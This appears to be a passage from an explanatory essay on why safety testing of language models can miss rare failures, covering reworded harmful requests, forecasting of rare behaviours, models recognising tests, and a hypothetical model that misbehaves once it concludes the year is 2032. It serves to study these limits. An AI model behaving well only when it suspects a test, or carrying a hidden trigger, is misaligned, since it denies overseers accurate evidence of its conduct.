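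Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another AI write 25 versions of each harmful request, keeping the same meaning and not trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million times. For the version most likely to get one, the estimate was 19%. Some users also search for failures on purpose, so failing inputs are more common in use than in any random test.

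Forecasting methods can account for a model being used more in deployment than in testing, but not for a change in what people ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add questions, and extend the trend. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is useful accuracy for a hundredfold extrapolation, but they drew both sets of questions from the same source, and deployed models answer billions of questions a day, far more than 90,000.

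### Tests that the model recognises

Tests of ordinary software can also miss unusual inputs, but a program rarely behaves better during a test unless someone has written code to make it do so, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests. A language model may be able to detect from the situation alone that it is being tested.

In one automated assessment, about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts included a statement that it might be in a test, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). These statements were especially common in strange scenarios. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the result an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

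The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate for the worst case, in which the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, only (1 − r)n of them provide any evidence, and the limit on the failure rate becomes

3 / ((1 − r)n).

If r, the share of tests the model recognises, is 13%, then 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 345 failures a day at a million uses a day, compared with 300 if the model recognises none. If r is 90%, the limit rises to 3,000. If the model recognises every test, clean results set no limit, however many there are. The 13% counts only the suspicions the model put into words, so we can't tell from it which of these cases is closest to the truth.

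Newer models have made this problem worse. References to being tested appeared much more often in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, than in that of its predecessor. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A few days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning to its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports signs that the model recognises tests. More tests of the same kind therefore can't settle whether these models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, though none of this proves that they do.

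Hilton gives an extreme example, in which a model behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032 and then does something completely different. A tester could put false dates on news articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising those details, such as the name of the president, so that at least a tiny share of the test inputs would lead the model to conclude that it is 2032. The tester would then estimate the probability of misbehaviour from the network's internal structure, without having to find one of those inputs. So far, researchers have made estimates from a network's internals only for small transformers and networks with random weights.
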